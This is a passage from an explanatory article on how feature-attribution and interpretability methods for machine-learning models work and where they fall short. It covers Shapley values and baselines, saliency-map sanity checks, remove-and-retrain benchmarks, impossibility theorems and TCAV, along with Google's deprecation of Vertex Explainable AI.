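|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 10 | 40 |
| History, then income | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. They add up to 50 but, like the attributions from Integrated Gradients, do not show how the features work together. Income alone adds 10 points and history alone adds 20, so the remaining 20 points appear only when the model has both. The Shapley values split these 20 points equally between the two features. An applicant who sees "income: 20" cannot tell that 10 of those points depend on the credit history.

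For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. Here v(S) is the score with only the features in S, and |S| is the number of those features. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the score when it joins S. For income in the loan example, S is either empty or contains only credit history. Each case has a weight of ½, so the sum is ½ × 10 + ½ × 30 = 20.

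The exact calculation becomes impractical as features are added, because each one doubles the number of sets to score. Two features require four scores, 10 require 1,024 and 20 require more than a million. The service therefore used an approximation called sampled Shapley, which adds the features one at a time in a limited number of random orders and averages the resulting changes. With 20 features and 10 random orders, this takes about 200 predictions to explain one. Google Cloud warns that the number of predictions can be "orders of magnitude larger" than in ordinary use. According to the sample notebook, explanations carry no charge beyond the price of predictions, but they take longer to process, so heavy use could require more machines.

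Sampling introduces an error that a completeness check cannot detect. If the software picked only the order that starts with income, it would attribute 10 points to income and 40 to credit history. Both would be 10 points off, but they would still add up to the correct total of 50. Developers can use the total to check whether they have taken enough steps with Integrated Gradients, but sampled Shapley gives the correct total for any number of orders. A customer has to increase the number of orders and see whether the attributions stabilize. As with most random sampling, halving the typical error takes about four times as many orders.

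Google used Sampled Shapley for AutoML's tabular models because they combine neural networks with many decision trees. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients, can't explain it. Sampled Shapley uses only the model's outputs, so it works with any model.

Google describes all the service's attribution methods as based on Shapley values, and one of them, Integrated Gradients, has a mathematical link to Shapley values. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain the link by dividing each feature's change from its baseline to its actual value into many small steps. If the steps are treated as separate features, their Shapley values approach the result of Integrated Gradients as the steps get smaller, provided that the model is smooth. With whole features,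 the results can differ. For a model that computes (x₁ + x₂)³, at the input (5, 1) and with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while Shapley values divide it into 170 and 46. A customer with a neural network could choose either method and get different numbers for the same prediction.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

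The loan example assumed that the model could score an applicant without knowing their income. A trained model usually cannot do this, because its formula needs a number for every input. To score an applicant on credit history alone, the software has to decide how to handle the missing income. In their survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey write that this decision is often the most consequential choice in a method based on Shapley values.

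Sundararajan and Najmi, who both worked at Google, compare several ways to handle the missing income. Baseline Shapley replaces it with a fixed value, such as the median. Random Baseline Shapley draws many replacements from the data and averages the results. Conditional Expectations Shapley, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the paper that introduced SHAP, averages the model's predictions for everyone in the data with the same credit history as the applicant.

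If income and credit history are statistically independent, averaging over random replacements gives the same result as averaging over people with the same history. If they are correlated, the results differ, and each approach has a drawback. Suppose people with long credit histories nearly always have high incomes. Replacing a high income with a low one then creates an applicant unlike anyone in the training data, and the model's score for such a person may be meaningless. Averaging over real people avoids this, but the attribution to a long credit history then includes the information it provides about income.

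Sundararajan and Najmi show that Conditional Expectations Shapley can give a feature the model ignores as much credit as the one it uses. Their example model outputs y² and never uses x. In almost all of the data, x is 1 and y is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, x and y are both 5 and the output is 25. Knowing either value is enough to identify this case, so whichever feature is considered first raises the average over matching cases from 2.5 to 25 and gets all 22.5 points. Conditional Expectations Shapley averages the two orders and attributes 11.25 to each feature. Baseline Shapley gives x zero whatever the baseline, because replacing x never changes the output.

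They found the same problem in real data on 442 diabetes patients. They trained a linear model to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model had ten features available but used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Expectations Shapley still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients had exactly the same values, all ten features received identical attributions. Any one value was now enough to identify the patient, so whichever feature was considered first received the full attribution. Counting patients with similar values as matches reduced the problem, but the attributions then depended on how similar the values had to be, and the researchers found no clear way to choose that threshold.

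These results apply most directly when software runs the conditional method on the unmodified training data. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that earlier researchers had used the method only with modifications, such as assuming that the features are independent. Its attributions to unused features are also not always a mistake. An engineer who wants to know which features the model uses needs unused features to get zero. But suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, and ethnicity is in the data but not in the model's formula. Baseline Shapley would give ethnicity zero, which might falsely reassure the auditor. The conditional method could show that ethnicity helps to predict the score, but not that the model used it.

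The choice also weakens the main theoretical argument for Shapley values, which is that no other method satisfies certain reasonable conditions. The theorems behind that argument assume every set of features already has a score and don't determine how to compute it. Sundararajan and Najmi also dispute Lundberg and Lee's proof that three conditions are enough to single out Shapley values, arguing that symmetry is needed too. For a product of three features, adding them in one fixed order meets Lundberg and Lee's three conditions but gives the last feature all the credit.

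Sundararajan and Najmi prove a different result for Baseline Shapley, with conditions that apply to the model, such as insensitivity to a feature's units. The user must still choose the baseline, which they see as an advantage. They give the example of a rejected loan applicant who can obtain a diploma but cannot change their age. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets zero attribution and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. This would probably be more useful to the applicant, but it would also hide any influence of age from someone checking for discrimination.

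The same effect occurs by default in Google's forecasting service. In Google Cloud's example, the software calculates what the forecast for a day with advertising would have been without it, since no advertising is the more common value. On a day without advertising, this replacement changes nothing, so advertising gets an attribution of zero, even if its absence is why the forecast is low.

### Explaining a prediction with similar examples

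The service also offered example-based explanations, which show other data items instead of feature scores. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Example-based Explanations improve ML via explainability* presents them mainly as a way to find problems in the data, such as wrong labels. Google researchers also tested similar examples on members of the public playing a drawing game.

The method represents each input by its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Google suggests taking these numbers from the second-to-last layer, where the network has usually learned to represent inputs in a way that is useful for the final decision. The service computes an embedding for each training example and stores them in a searchable index, which can take several hours to build, according to Google Cloud's *Configure example-based explanations*. When a new input arrives,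 the service computes its embedding and returns the training examples with the closest embeddings.

In an example from Google Cloud, a model that sorts images into birds and planes confidently mistakes a bird for a plane. The bird appears as a dark silhouette, and the closest training images are all silhouettes of planes. This suggests that the training data contain too few bird silhouettes and that the developer should collect more. If the closest images had mostly been birds, the data would have been adequate, and Google would suggest a more complex model, such as one with more layers. A saliency map could show that the model relied on the bird's outline, but not that the training data had too few bird silhouettes.

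Similar examples can also help users judge how far to trust a prediction. In another of Google's examples, a model predicts that a patient has flu. If the most similar patients in the training data all had flu, the doctor can have more confidence in the prediction. If some had only a cold, the case deserves a closer look, and the doctor's diagnosis can become a new training label. An input far from every training example is probably unlike anything the model has learned from, even if the model's confidence score is high.

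This kind of explanation leaves the reader to work out what the examples have in common. The plane images might be close to the bird because of the dark shapes or because of the bright sky, and the service doesn't identify which. A close example also may not have influenced the model's training, since the distance measures only how similarly the trained model represents two inputs.

The result also depends on the layer. Google advises developers to try several layers and choose one either by a measure, such as how often the neighbours belong to the right class, or by whether the examples look sensible. Choosing by appearance favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, because a developer might reject a layer whose odd-looking neighbours accurately reflect what the model has learned.

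### Google's own warnings

The first limit listed in Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* is that each attribution is only a local explanation. In the bike example, warm weather might add two minutes to a Saturday ride in the park and take two minutes off a weekday commute. Google recommends combining the attributions from a whole dataset to get an approximate overall picture. A simple average could give temperature an importance of zero, because the positive and negative values would cancel out. Google's database product BigQuery avoids this by averaging the attributions' absolute values, which would give temperature an importance of two minutes. But this number doesn't show that warmth lengthens some rides and shortens others.

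Google also warns that attributions show only the patterns that the model found, not real relationships in the world. A high attribution for temperature doesn't prove that warm weather makes people cycle for longer, since the cause may be tourists who take long rides and visit in summer. Rain may have an effect even if its attribution is low, because the model may have picked up the same information from humidity. Frey had already mentioned this limit at the launch, and Moore asked all users to read an accompanying white paper that covered the difference between correlation and causation. The warning matters most to a business that wants to act on an explanation, because a sales model's heavy reliance on advertising is a poor reason on its own to buy more advertising.

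Attributions alone cannot establish that a model is fair, unbiased or of good quality, but Google encourages customers to use them to look for bias, for example in Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview*. A large attribution for age in a hiring model is a reason to investigate. A small one cannot rule out discrimination, because other features, such as the year of graduation, may reveal a person's age.

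Attributions are also limited as a guide to repairing a model because, as Google acknowledges, they don't always show whether a fault lies in the model or in its training data. Attackers can manipulate them, as they can predictions, by making small changes to an input. Google states that sampling more orders can change attributions dramatically, and that using a different baseline can change them significantly. Customers could adjust these settings for models they had built themselves, but the advice on doing so did not apply to AutoML models.

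### The end of the service

Google deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026, stopped adding features, and will shut the service down on 16 March 2027. In its list of deprecated products, Google Cloud advises customers to consider the open-source libraries SHAP and LIME instead. It gives no reason for the deprecation there or in the brief release note of 16 March that appears in Releasebot's *Vertex AI Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

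On 22 April 2026, Google made Vertex AI part of a new product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The announcement in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) has a table of old and new feature names, which does not include Vertex Explainable AI. The new platform's documentation still describes feature attributions, however. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* has the same bike-ride example, the same sampled Shapley method and largely the same warnings, and it does not mention the shutdown. It is therefore unclear whether customers can still request these attributions from the new platform after March 2027. Google Cloud announced no replacement in the platform's release notes between 9 September and 21 October 2026.

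BigQuery ML, which lets customers train models inside Google's BigQuery database by writing queries, still offers explanations, and Google Cloud documents its explanation functions without any notice of deprecation. ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT returns a prediction with its attributions, and ML.GLOBAL_EXPLAIN summarises the attributions over a whole evaluation dataset. The method depends on the model. For linear models, BigQuery multiplies each weight by the feature's standardised value. For groups of decision trees, it can use Tree SHAP, which uses the trees' structure to compute exact values without sampling. For neural networks, it uses Integrated Gradients. For many forecasting models, it instead splits the forecast into parts such as the long-term trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects.

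These functions cover only some of what Vertex Explainable AI offered. They explain models that use tabular data, so they don't replace XRAI's maps of photographs. SHAP and LIME can explain many kinds of model, but both produce feature attributions, so customers who used similar examples as explanations will need another tool to find them. Switching to SHAP can also change the attributions even if the model stays the same. For example, if a bank has been replacing missing incomes with the median and its new software averages over a sample of customers, the attribution for an applicant's income may be higher or lower than before.

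## Testing whether saliency maps reflect the model

When two attribution methods disagree about a prediction, a developer has no correct answer to compare them with. Researchers at Google Brain therefore looked for a test that could at least show that a method was unsuitable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), they reasoned that if a map explains what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

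One example is a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The researchers computed a guided backpropagation map for the trained network and another for a copy whose weights were all random. The two maps were nearly identical. A doctor who studied the first map would learn nothing about how the network estimated the age, because a network with random weights produced nearly the same map.

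### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test begins with a trained network and a saliency map for one image. The researchers replace the weights of the top layer, closest to the output, with random numbers and compute the map again. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. In a second version, they randomize a single layer and leave the others trained.

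They ran this test on Inception v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, randomizing it in 17 steps. They also used two smaller types of network, one convolutional and one not, which they trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The models were accurate before randomization. The digit classifiers, for example, were right on 99.2% and 98.7% of the test images.

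In the second test, the researchers shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and train a new network with the same procedure until it predicts the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. It can do this only by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency map for an image resembles the map from a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't be explaining the relationship between images and labels, because shuffling removed that relationship from the second network's training data.

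Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity between maps. Spearman rank correlation is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it both with signed attributions and with absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike. For the photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. As a check, they compared real maps with random noise, and all the measures were close to zero.

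The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Neither map changed in any of the networks, no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Shuffling the labels altered the guided backpropagation maps somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class.

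Integrated Gradients and the simpler method of multiplying each pixel by its gradient both gave mixed results. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the maps still showed the bird's outline after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomized. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

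### Why a map can look convincing and still fail

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no model or training data, so it can't explain a classifier's decision. Yet when Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps, it looked strikingly similar to some of them, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants.

The researchers traced part of the resemblance to the architecture of image classifiers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image, and a ReLU then passes or blocks the result at each position. In a network with one such layer and a 3 × 3 filter, whose outputs are added up, the gradient for a pixel depends only on which ReLUs around it are passing a signal. That pattern is the same across a patch of even sky, so all the pixels there get the same gradient, but at the edge of a wing the pattern changes and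 the gradient changes with it. This happens even with a random filter. The researchers suggest, but have not proved, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

Another reason Integrated Gradients can reproduce the image is that it multiplies the gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, this difference is the photograph itself, so replacing the gradient with random numbers gives a speckled version of the photograph in which the bird is still recognizable.

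Most people asked why a photograph shows a bird would point to the bird's outline, so a saliency map that highlights the outline seems to confirm that the network reasons sensibly. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here. The map is plausible in the sense used earlier, but its plausibility comes from the photograph.

### Did the test treat Integrated Gradients fairly?

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), two of the method's inventors blamed this finding on two choices in the analysis.

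The first choice was to use a black baseline. About 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with this baseline each of them gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation even if the rest is noise. Sundararajan and Taly demonstrated this with pairs of random lists, whose correlation exceeded 0.8 when half of the entries were zero in both lists. The second choice was to take absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks dropped to zero. When they took absolute values but counted only the pixels that weren't black, it levelled off at about 0.4, roughly the correlation between two random maps multiplied by the same image.

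They claimed only that the evidence against the method was weak, not that they had shown it was trustworthy. They also conceded that people look at pictures rather than the numbers, so a careless picture can lose information the numbers contain. The later paper reported correlations both with and without signs, which more or less resolved the disagreement. Signed attributions from Integrated Gradients depend on the trained weights, but a developer who looks at a black-and-white heatmap of absolute values may mostly be seeing the original photograph.

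In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared maps with and without the multiplication by the difference from the baseline. Without it, maps from Inception began to look random by the third stage of randomization, and their similarity to the original map was almost half that of the standard version. However, the attributions also no longer added up to the change in the output. The researchers advise users to look at both versions.

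Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative, and both versions of Integrated Gradients changed as soon as they randomized the first layer. A word's attribution is a sum over the many numbers in its embedding, and they think the structure of the input largely cancels out in that sum. The method's failures on photographs therefore don't reliably predict how it behaves on text.

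### Does the result depend on the task?

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of images could have produced the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may well respond to the digit, as a trained network should. Faithful maps for the two networks would then look alike. ImageNet photographs tend to have a single object in the centre, which raises the same worry.

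They designed tasks in which a trained network should focus on a part of the image that a random network would not single out. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one. The plain gradient did the same, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method on these tasks.

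This is good evidence that guided backpropagation is sometimes sensitive to the model. But a doctor still couldn't learn from the X-ray map what training had added, whatever the reason for the match between the trained and the random network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map used for debugging must depend on the model. They worry that, with carefully chosen tasks, so many methods will pass that the test can't distinguish between them.

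A saliency method's results on these tests depend on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three networks that locate objects in photographs. On their scale, where a higher score means that the map responded more to randomization, guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 but only 1 on Faster R-CNN. It scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, and guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, so the two methods are the same there. The scores rest on visual judgements of only 15 images, but this explanation doesn't depend on the sample.

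### What randomization leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more technical objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, having noticed that the randomization test disagreed with another kind of test. In the other test, they replaced the regions that each method ranked highest with blurred patches and recorded how far the class probability fell. On 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation substantially outperformed the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in this test, although it does far worse on the randomization test.

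One is that the similarity measure rewards noise. The formula for SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two map patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A "method" that ignored the model and drew new random dots every time would thus get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its success to being noisy.

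The other reason is that randomizing from the top down doesn't destroy everything. The lower layers keep their trained weights until last, and if these layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strong signals also tend to survive. Binder and colleagues consider a single neuron with random weights that receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs. They prove that if the strong inputs are at least ten times as large, the weak ones have at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one layer of such a network, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. The model had barely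 changed, so a faithful map should not change much either.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects an explanation at all, but not which of two passing methods is better. They do not dispute that changing a model's behaviour should change its explanation. They admit that their own blurring test, like all erasure tests, has the weakness of evaluating the model on unnatural images.

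The test still supports a useful conclusion, though a narrower one than the 2018 verdicts on individual methods. If a network's predictions have collapsed but its saliency map looks the same, the map is no help in debugging that network. Passing the test proves very little, since random dots also pass. Because the result varies with the network, the task and the way the map is drawn, developers would do better to run the test on their own model than to rely on a published list of methods that passed.

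### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues, also at Google Brain, addressed the main weakness of the erasure test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The test gives a model images with holes, which are unlike the images it was trained on. Their method, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), trains a new model on images with holes.

The researchers first use the method under examination to rank the pixels of every training and test image. They then replace a fixed share of the pixels, highest-ranked first, with a constant value, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each method and each share of pixels. If accuracy falls sharply, the replaced pixels must have contained information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which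 features were informative, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of all features and began removing the informative ones.

Deleting the pixels that many popular methods ranked as most important in photographs did no more harm than deleting the same number at random. The exceptions were variants that combine many noisy maps, particularly those that square the gradients before averaging them or take their variance. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) later ran the benchmark on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that Integrated Gradients did poorly despite the axioms it satisfies, while Grad-CAM was among the best.

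A faithful map can still score poorly on this benchmark. Suppose that every dog in the data has pointed ears and a collar, and that the original model uses only the collar. A faithful map marks the collar. When the collars are removed and a new network is trained, it learns to use the ears, its accuracy hardly drops, and the map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. The benchmark measures how much information the pixels contained for a newly trained network, which may use different features from the network the map was supposed to explain.

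The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the label. If a method neatly deletes the cat from every picture of a cat, it leaves a cat-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognize the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this as a spurious correlation between the mask and the label. The method that found the cat most precisely might get a worse score than one that scattered its deletions.

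*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced a widely used remedy called ROAD. It fills each hole with values estimated from the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the shape of the hole hard to detect. The test then needs no retraining, which cuts the running time by 99%. ROAD was still in use in 2026, when *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reported that its new variant got the best overall ROAD score on three ImageNet classifiers. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry maps, so a smooth heatmap's high score could reflect its smoothness as much as its faithfulness.

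### What a complete attribution cannot tell the user

All these tests check whether a map depends on the model. Users usually want to know something more practical, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about how the output would change if one feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attribution can answer such questions. All four authors had links to Google: Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim through Google DeepMind, and Blair Bilodeau through an internship at Google Brain.

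The saturated function from the discussion of Integrated Gradients shows the difficulty. At x = 2, with a baseline of zero, its attribution is 1, yet small changes to x don't change the output. Because the function has only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at x minus the output at the baseline, so it is easy to construct other models with the same attribution.

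| How the output behaves from x = 0 to just beyond 2 | Attribution at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Rises steadily, reaching 1 at x = 2 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls, passing 1 at x = 2 | 1 | Output falls |
| Stays at 1 throughout | 0 | None |

A user who knows only that the attribution is 1 can't tell whether raising x would help, hurt or do nothing. Conversely, the models in the first and last rows behave identically near x = 2 but get different attributions. The plain gradient would distinguish the first three models, with values of 0, ½ and −1.

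The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity has a narrower meaning here than before. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. The theorem also requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Finally, the family of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions made of a few straight pieces, like those in the table. ReLU networks easily meet this condition.

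Suppose a user has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". Under the theorem, the user's worst-case chances of recognizing a rising model and of recognizing a falling one add up to at most 1, whatever rule the user applies to the attributions. Tossing a coin already gives a total of 1, with ½ for each. The proof follows the table. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both by bending the function somewhere between the neighbourhood and the baseline.

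The paper gives two reasons to think the problem extends beyond worst-case models that training might never produce. First, for a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. Second, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range to see how each network responded, then checked whether the attributions would have predicted the response. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tables, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing, although the features tested were single pixels, which few users care about individually.

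Despite the theorem, the attribution of 1 correctly describes how the output at x = 2 differs from the output at the baseline. It is a mistake to read it as a forecast, but experts do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patient survival across the trial.

Their solution is to state the question precisely and test it directly by changing the feature and recording the model's output. In one example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the user wants to know whether changing them by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations of the model would detect such an effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By the same formula, a single pixel would need only five evaluations, so the number required rises steeply with the number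 of features. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change. But a lender who wants to know how a higher income would affect the result for one applicant needs only a few extra predictions, so there seems to be little reason to use an attribution instead.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when some of them carry nearly the same information, such as income and tax paid. Training the same kind of model twice may produce one that relies on income and another, equally accurate, that relies on tax. A faithful ranking would have to change between the two models, so it would not be stable. As a compromise, the paper proposes averaging the attributions over many trained models, which leaves the correlated features unranked against one another.

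### Maps that follow whatever stands out

Perhaps the most common argument for saliency maps is that they help find spurious correlations. In a well-known case, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark that a classifier was using to recognize horses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the map had highlighted the watermark because the model used it or simply because it stood out.

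They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped tell them apart. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it did not help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and computed maps for the same test images, with and without the watermark, using five methods: Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation.

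The watermark hardly scored higher in the first group than in the second, though it should have scored much higher if the maps reflected what the networks had learned. In all three groups, pixels under a watermark received about twice the average attribution, and the same pixels received about the average when the watermark was absent. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been a real or meaningless clue in training accounted for 2% to 3%. Attributions to the watermark were highest in the networks trained on images without one.

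An edge detector produced the same pattern, much as it had in 2018. The researchers then reversed the colour coding, so that darker pixels had higher values. The images contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well, but three of the five methods no longer gave the watermark extra attribution.

In all three groups, the gradient-based version of SHAP and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did so in the two groups trained with watermarks. These methods apparently responded to high pixel values. Deconvolution and the other variant of layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to its edges.

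A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images instead of adding a watermark. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to lightness in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training.

Clark and colleagues took absolute values, a choice Sundararajan and Taly had criticized, so signed attributions might do better. They also didn't test Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, the two methods that had passed the randomization tests. The difference between a real clue and a meaningless one was statistically reliable but too small to see in a single map.

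The result is relevant to the chest X-rays that Google's chief AI scientist described, where explanations led the team to marks that doctors had made on the images. A highlighted mark is a good reason to investigate, but a map might highlight a mark that the model ignores. Testing the model on different data gives firmer evidence. Clark and colleagues took the networks that had learned the watermark clue and tested them on new images in which the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Their score for telling the two animals apart fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The networks trained on meaningless watermarks scored 0.89 on the same images.

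## Concept activation vectors: explanations in human terms

Even a faithful saliency map shows only where the evidence for a prediction lies. If a map highlights a zebra's flank, the network may have responded to the stripes, the colours or the shape of the body. Each map also covers a single photograph, so a developer who wants to know what matters for zebras in general has to look through many maps. Google researchers Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The method starts from the user's own question, such as whether stripes matter to the class "zebra".

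### From example images to a score

The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped fabrics, and a set of random pictures. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes, and the pictures do not have to come from its training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect just 30 pictures of each concept.

The software runs all these pictures through the trained network and records the activations, the numbers a chosen layer outputs. It then trains a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary between the activations of the striped pictures and those of the random ones. The concept activation vector for "striped" is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side.

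The next step is to check whether moving in that direction raises the zebra score. For a zebra photograph x, the software computes

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, h is the function that the rest of the network computes to turn them into the raw zebra score, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. S is a directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes as the activations move towards "striped". Suppose the layer has only two neurons and the vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of h for one photograph is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the gradient for another photograph is (1, −1), then S = −0.2 and the same move lowers the score.

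The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.80. A score near 0 means the concept usually counts against the class, and a score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, and a meaningless vector may happen to raise the zebra score for most zebras. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. A t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. In every layer that passed, "striped" was the most important of the textures tested.

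*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a concept's scores with those of many random "concepts", whose vectors come only from random pictures. This can be a stricter test. If random concepts average 0.75 in some layer, a score of 0.80 for stripes is much less impressive than it would be against a baseline of 0.5.

Neither test measures the size of the effect, because the TCAV score uses only the sign of S. A concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in all 100 photographs gets 1.00, while one that raises it greatly in 80 and lowers it slightly in 20 gets 0.80. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could include the magnitude. The score also doesn't depend on whether the concept is visible in a given photograph, since S describes what a little more of it would do. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account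 for 80% of the decision.

### What the scores revealed about image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results matched common sense, with red being important for classifying fire engines and Siberian huskies for classifying dogsleds. For dumbbells, the most important of the concepts they tried was "arms", which fits earlier images generated from a network's neurons that showed a dumbbell with an arm holding it.

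Other results suggested biases in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a particular race. Neither network had classes for gender or race. A saliency map could have highlighted a person in a picture of an apron, but the developer would have had to guess that gender was the relevant property.

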